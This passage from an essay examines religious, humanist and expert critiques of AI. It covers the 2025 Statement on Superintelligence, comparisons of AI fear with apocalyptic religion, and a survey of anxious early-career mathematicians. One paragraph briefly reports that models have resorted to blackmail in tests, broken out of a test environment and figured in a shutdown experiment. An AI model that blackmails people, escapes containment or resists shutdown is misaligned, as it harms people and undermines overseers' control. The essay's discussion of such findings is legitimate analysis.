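Technical researchers have the least to say about this case, because the program does what its users want and so counts as aligned with them. Someone who worries about misspecified objectives might ask whether the company had rewarded the program for long conversations. If it had, the solitude could be an unintended result, like the racing boat's circles. But the objection is weak if the users learn this and still approve.

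Critics who locate the image of God in relationships have much more to say, and they can cite God's declaration in Genesis that it is not good for the man to be alone. They can object that these users give a machine the time and affection they might have given to people. The objection cannot be only to solitude, because Christians have long honoured hermits, who withdraw to be with God. Even so, a priest might be glad of the program for a housebound parishioner who had nobody else to talk to.

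Humanists would disagree with each other about how much weight to give users' freedom. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. He thought they would have good reason not to spend their lives in it, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had done them. A humanist who agrees will think the companion's users are missing real friendship. One who cares more about liberty will reply that adults may live as they please, just as they may read novels instead of socializing. Lay critics may be stricter about children than about adults. The parents who testified to the Senate had lost teenagers, and the government has less reason to intervene when the user is a contented adult.

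### The Statement on Superintelligence

People with such different reasons can still sign the same demand. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public firmly supports it and most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. More than 71,000 people have signed.

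The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They include Hinton, Bengio and Russell, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and the evangelical leaders Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

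The two conditions address different objections. Scientific consensus addresses the fear that people will lose control of the machines, while public support addresses the complaint that companies are changing everyone's life without asking. The residents of Bow said something close to this about the data centre. A developer could meet one condition without the other. Scientists might agree that a superintelligence was safe while voters refused to let it take their jobs. If voters instead wanted a system that scientists considered dangerous, the prohibition would stay in place against the public's wishes.

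People who would never accept superintelligence can also support the statement, because its conditions are a minimum and a signatory can believe that others are needed too, or that none would ever be enough. The signatories seem to disagree on this point in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a version of the announcement that the institute posted the following March. Russell described the statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which suggests that such measures would satisfy him. Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous and unnecessary. If he means that it is wrong in itself, no proof of safety would change his mind. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained of AI that grooms children and makes money from advertisements, but ordinary AI can do both,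 and the prohibition would not stop it.

Several signatories agreed that people could have AI tools for curing diseases without building superintelligence. They did not settle who would own a safe superintelligence, what would happen to the people it replaced, how governments would enforce the prohibition, or which public would have to agree. The obedient machine that does all human work, for example, could meet both conditions and still belong to one company. Answering any of these questions would probably have lost them signatures.

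The institute also published a US poll in which 64 percent thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because the other 95 percent could include people who were undecided or wanted only modest rules.

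### Whether fear of AI is a religion in disguise

Some critics think that technical researchers have more in common with religious believers than they realise, and that their fear is a secular religion. This idea owes much to *Apocalyptic AI*, in which the religion scholar Geraci (2008) compared popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both kinds of author feel alienated from the world, long for a new one, and expect people to enter it in a purified form. In the technological version, people copy their minds into machines and become immortal.

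Geraci mainly described hopes, not fears. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, trace the movement to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to machine bodies. Neither Wiener's worry about a bottle factory nor an engineer's demand for better tests involves that hope.

Later writers applied the comparison to people who fear AI. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) finds the same six stages in religious prophecies and in warnings about AI: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of troubles, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the rescuer is the researcher who solves alignment. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

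The conclusion does not follow, because a warning can resemble an old story and still be true. People who hear that a river is rising should check the water level even if the report reminds them of Noah. The likeness is also incomplete, since Thelot describes the catastrophe as a necessary step towards paradise, whereas worried researchers want to prevent it. Many of them expect great benefits from safe AI, but their arguments about control do not depend on that expectation.

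Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas and visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, accepts much of the likeness. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, he notes that medieval theologians distinguished what God actually does from everything an all-powerful God could do, much as researchers now distinguish aligned from unaligned superintelligence. But he points out that an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, while extinction ends it and leaves no one to care about right and wrong.

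Moynihan also recalls an older dispute about whether an idea's religious origins discredit it. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was illegitimate because it was a secular form of Christian hope. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people had come to believe in progress through their own discoveries and inventions, and then asked too much of progress because Christianity had taught them to expect answers to everything. Moynihan suspects something similar has happened with AI. He sees a trace of religion in the hope that an aligned superintelligence will provide a final, perfect answer to life's questions, but he still considers the risks real.

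The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made a stronger version of the charge in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). In a passage reprinted by (Roughly) Daily (2023), he asked whether very clever people are especially prone to "religious conversion about AI risk" and especially good at converting others. He suggested judging a strange argument from the outside as well as on its merits; for example, if strangers in robes argue brilliantly that a flying saucer is coming, a sensible person can stay at home without finding the flaw in their argument.

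This outside view provides some evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that false warnings resemble end-of-the-world stories twice as often as true ones do. Someone who had put the risk at 10 percent should lower it to about 5 percent, which is still high enough to take seriously. The outside view is most useful to people who cannot assess the argument itself, and it should matter less as direct evidence comes in.

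Cegłowski also thought AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment", according to Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026). That was a reasonable complaint about superintelligence in 2016. Since then, researchers have seen models resort to blackmail in tests and break out of a test environment. These results do not show what a superintelligence would do, but researchers can repeat the tests, change the instructions and find out they were wrong, as happened with Palisade's shutdown experiment.

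The comparison with religion can still be useful. Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, calls the term "secular religion" "not a gotcha but a guidepost" in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026). She uses it to notice where people invoke a promised future to make demands on the present, as when technology executives announce an "intelligence age". Religious critics have little reason to use the term as an insult, since they do not think being religious makes a belief false.

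### Mathematicians who give humanist reasons

Many young mathematicians fear for their subject as well as for human survival. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions in September and early October. Of these, 69.9 percent thought they had become less likely, over the previous couple of months, to stay in academic mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge adds that 77 percent felt less motivated to do research and 10 percent felt more motivated. Of those who used AI in their research, 55 percent disliked doing so and 31 percent liked it.

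Many respondents worried about finding a job, as a truck driver might. Others gave reasons similar to Weizenbaum's. One compared an AI's proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is solid, but someone who walks across never touches the valley below. In the same way, someone who follows the proof knows that it is correct without knowing why. Another respondent had begun asking AI to explain difficult arguments, and found it harder each time to work through the next one alone.

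Senior mathematicians have defended the same values. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, wrote that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. If he is right, a machine could prove every theorem correctly without achieving that goal. Baker (2026) has used AI to prove new theorems and calls it a fantastic tool in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. But he also makes a precautionary argument, about a culture rather than human lives, when he asks what mathematicians will do to protect what matters before it is "irreversibly destroyed".

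Some respondents thought such worries missed the larger danger. One felt like a dinosaur wondering whether the shadow of an approaching meteor would spoil a trip to the beach. Others were not troubled by the loss of human discovery. One wanted to know the answers and did not mind who found them. Another thought it illogical to call mathematics beautiful and then give it up because a machine does it better.

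Brandenberger and colleagues do not present the survey as rigorous. They distributed it through colleagues, email lists and group chats, so anxious people may have been more likely to answer. Almost all the responses came before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more problems, and opinions may have changed since.

### Whose expertise counts

Brandenberger and colleagues ran the survey partly because famous mathematicians with secure jobs had dominated the discussion. Jacob Tsimerman, for example, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team just after winning a Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics. He told Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that he was using the publicity to direct people into AI safety, so a medal for mathematics also helped him get a hearing on AI. Fame can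 matter more than any expertise, as in the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), which names Prince Harry before Hinton, a Nobel laureate.

Warnings from AI researchers can attract enormous attention, as Jacob Coxon's resignation did, but they don't necessarily influence the industry. The 2023 pause letter made headlines but had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Hollywood's screenwriters knew far less about AI, but they won an enforceable rule because they could stop work.

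People who build AI also have less authority on how others will use it than on whether developers can control it. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would be better at reading scans. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. To predict employment, Hinton would also have had to know what else radiologists do, who is liable for a mistake, and how many more scans doctors would order. Doctors, lawyers and economists know more about these things than computer scientists.

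Technical training helps even less in judging the companion program, because training neural networks doesn't make anyone an expert on friendship. A researcher may have wise views on whether the program's users live well, but so may people without that training, such as a novelist or a widow who talks to a chatbot every evening.

People who have to live with a technology also know things its builders do not. A doctoral student can describe how it feels when a machine solves a problem she had hoped to spend years on. Her experience is good evidence of what she has lost, but not of what AI can do. One respondent to the mathematicians' survey, for example, thought AI "seems capable only of plagiarism", months after it had begun to solve famous open problems.
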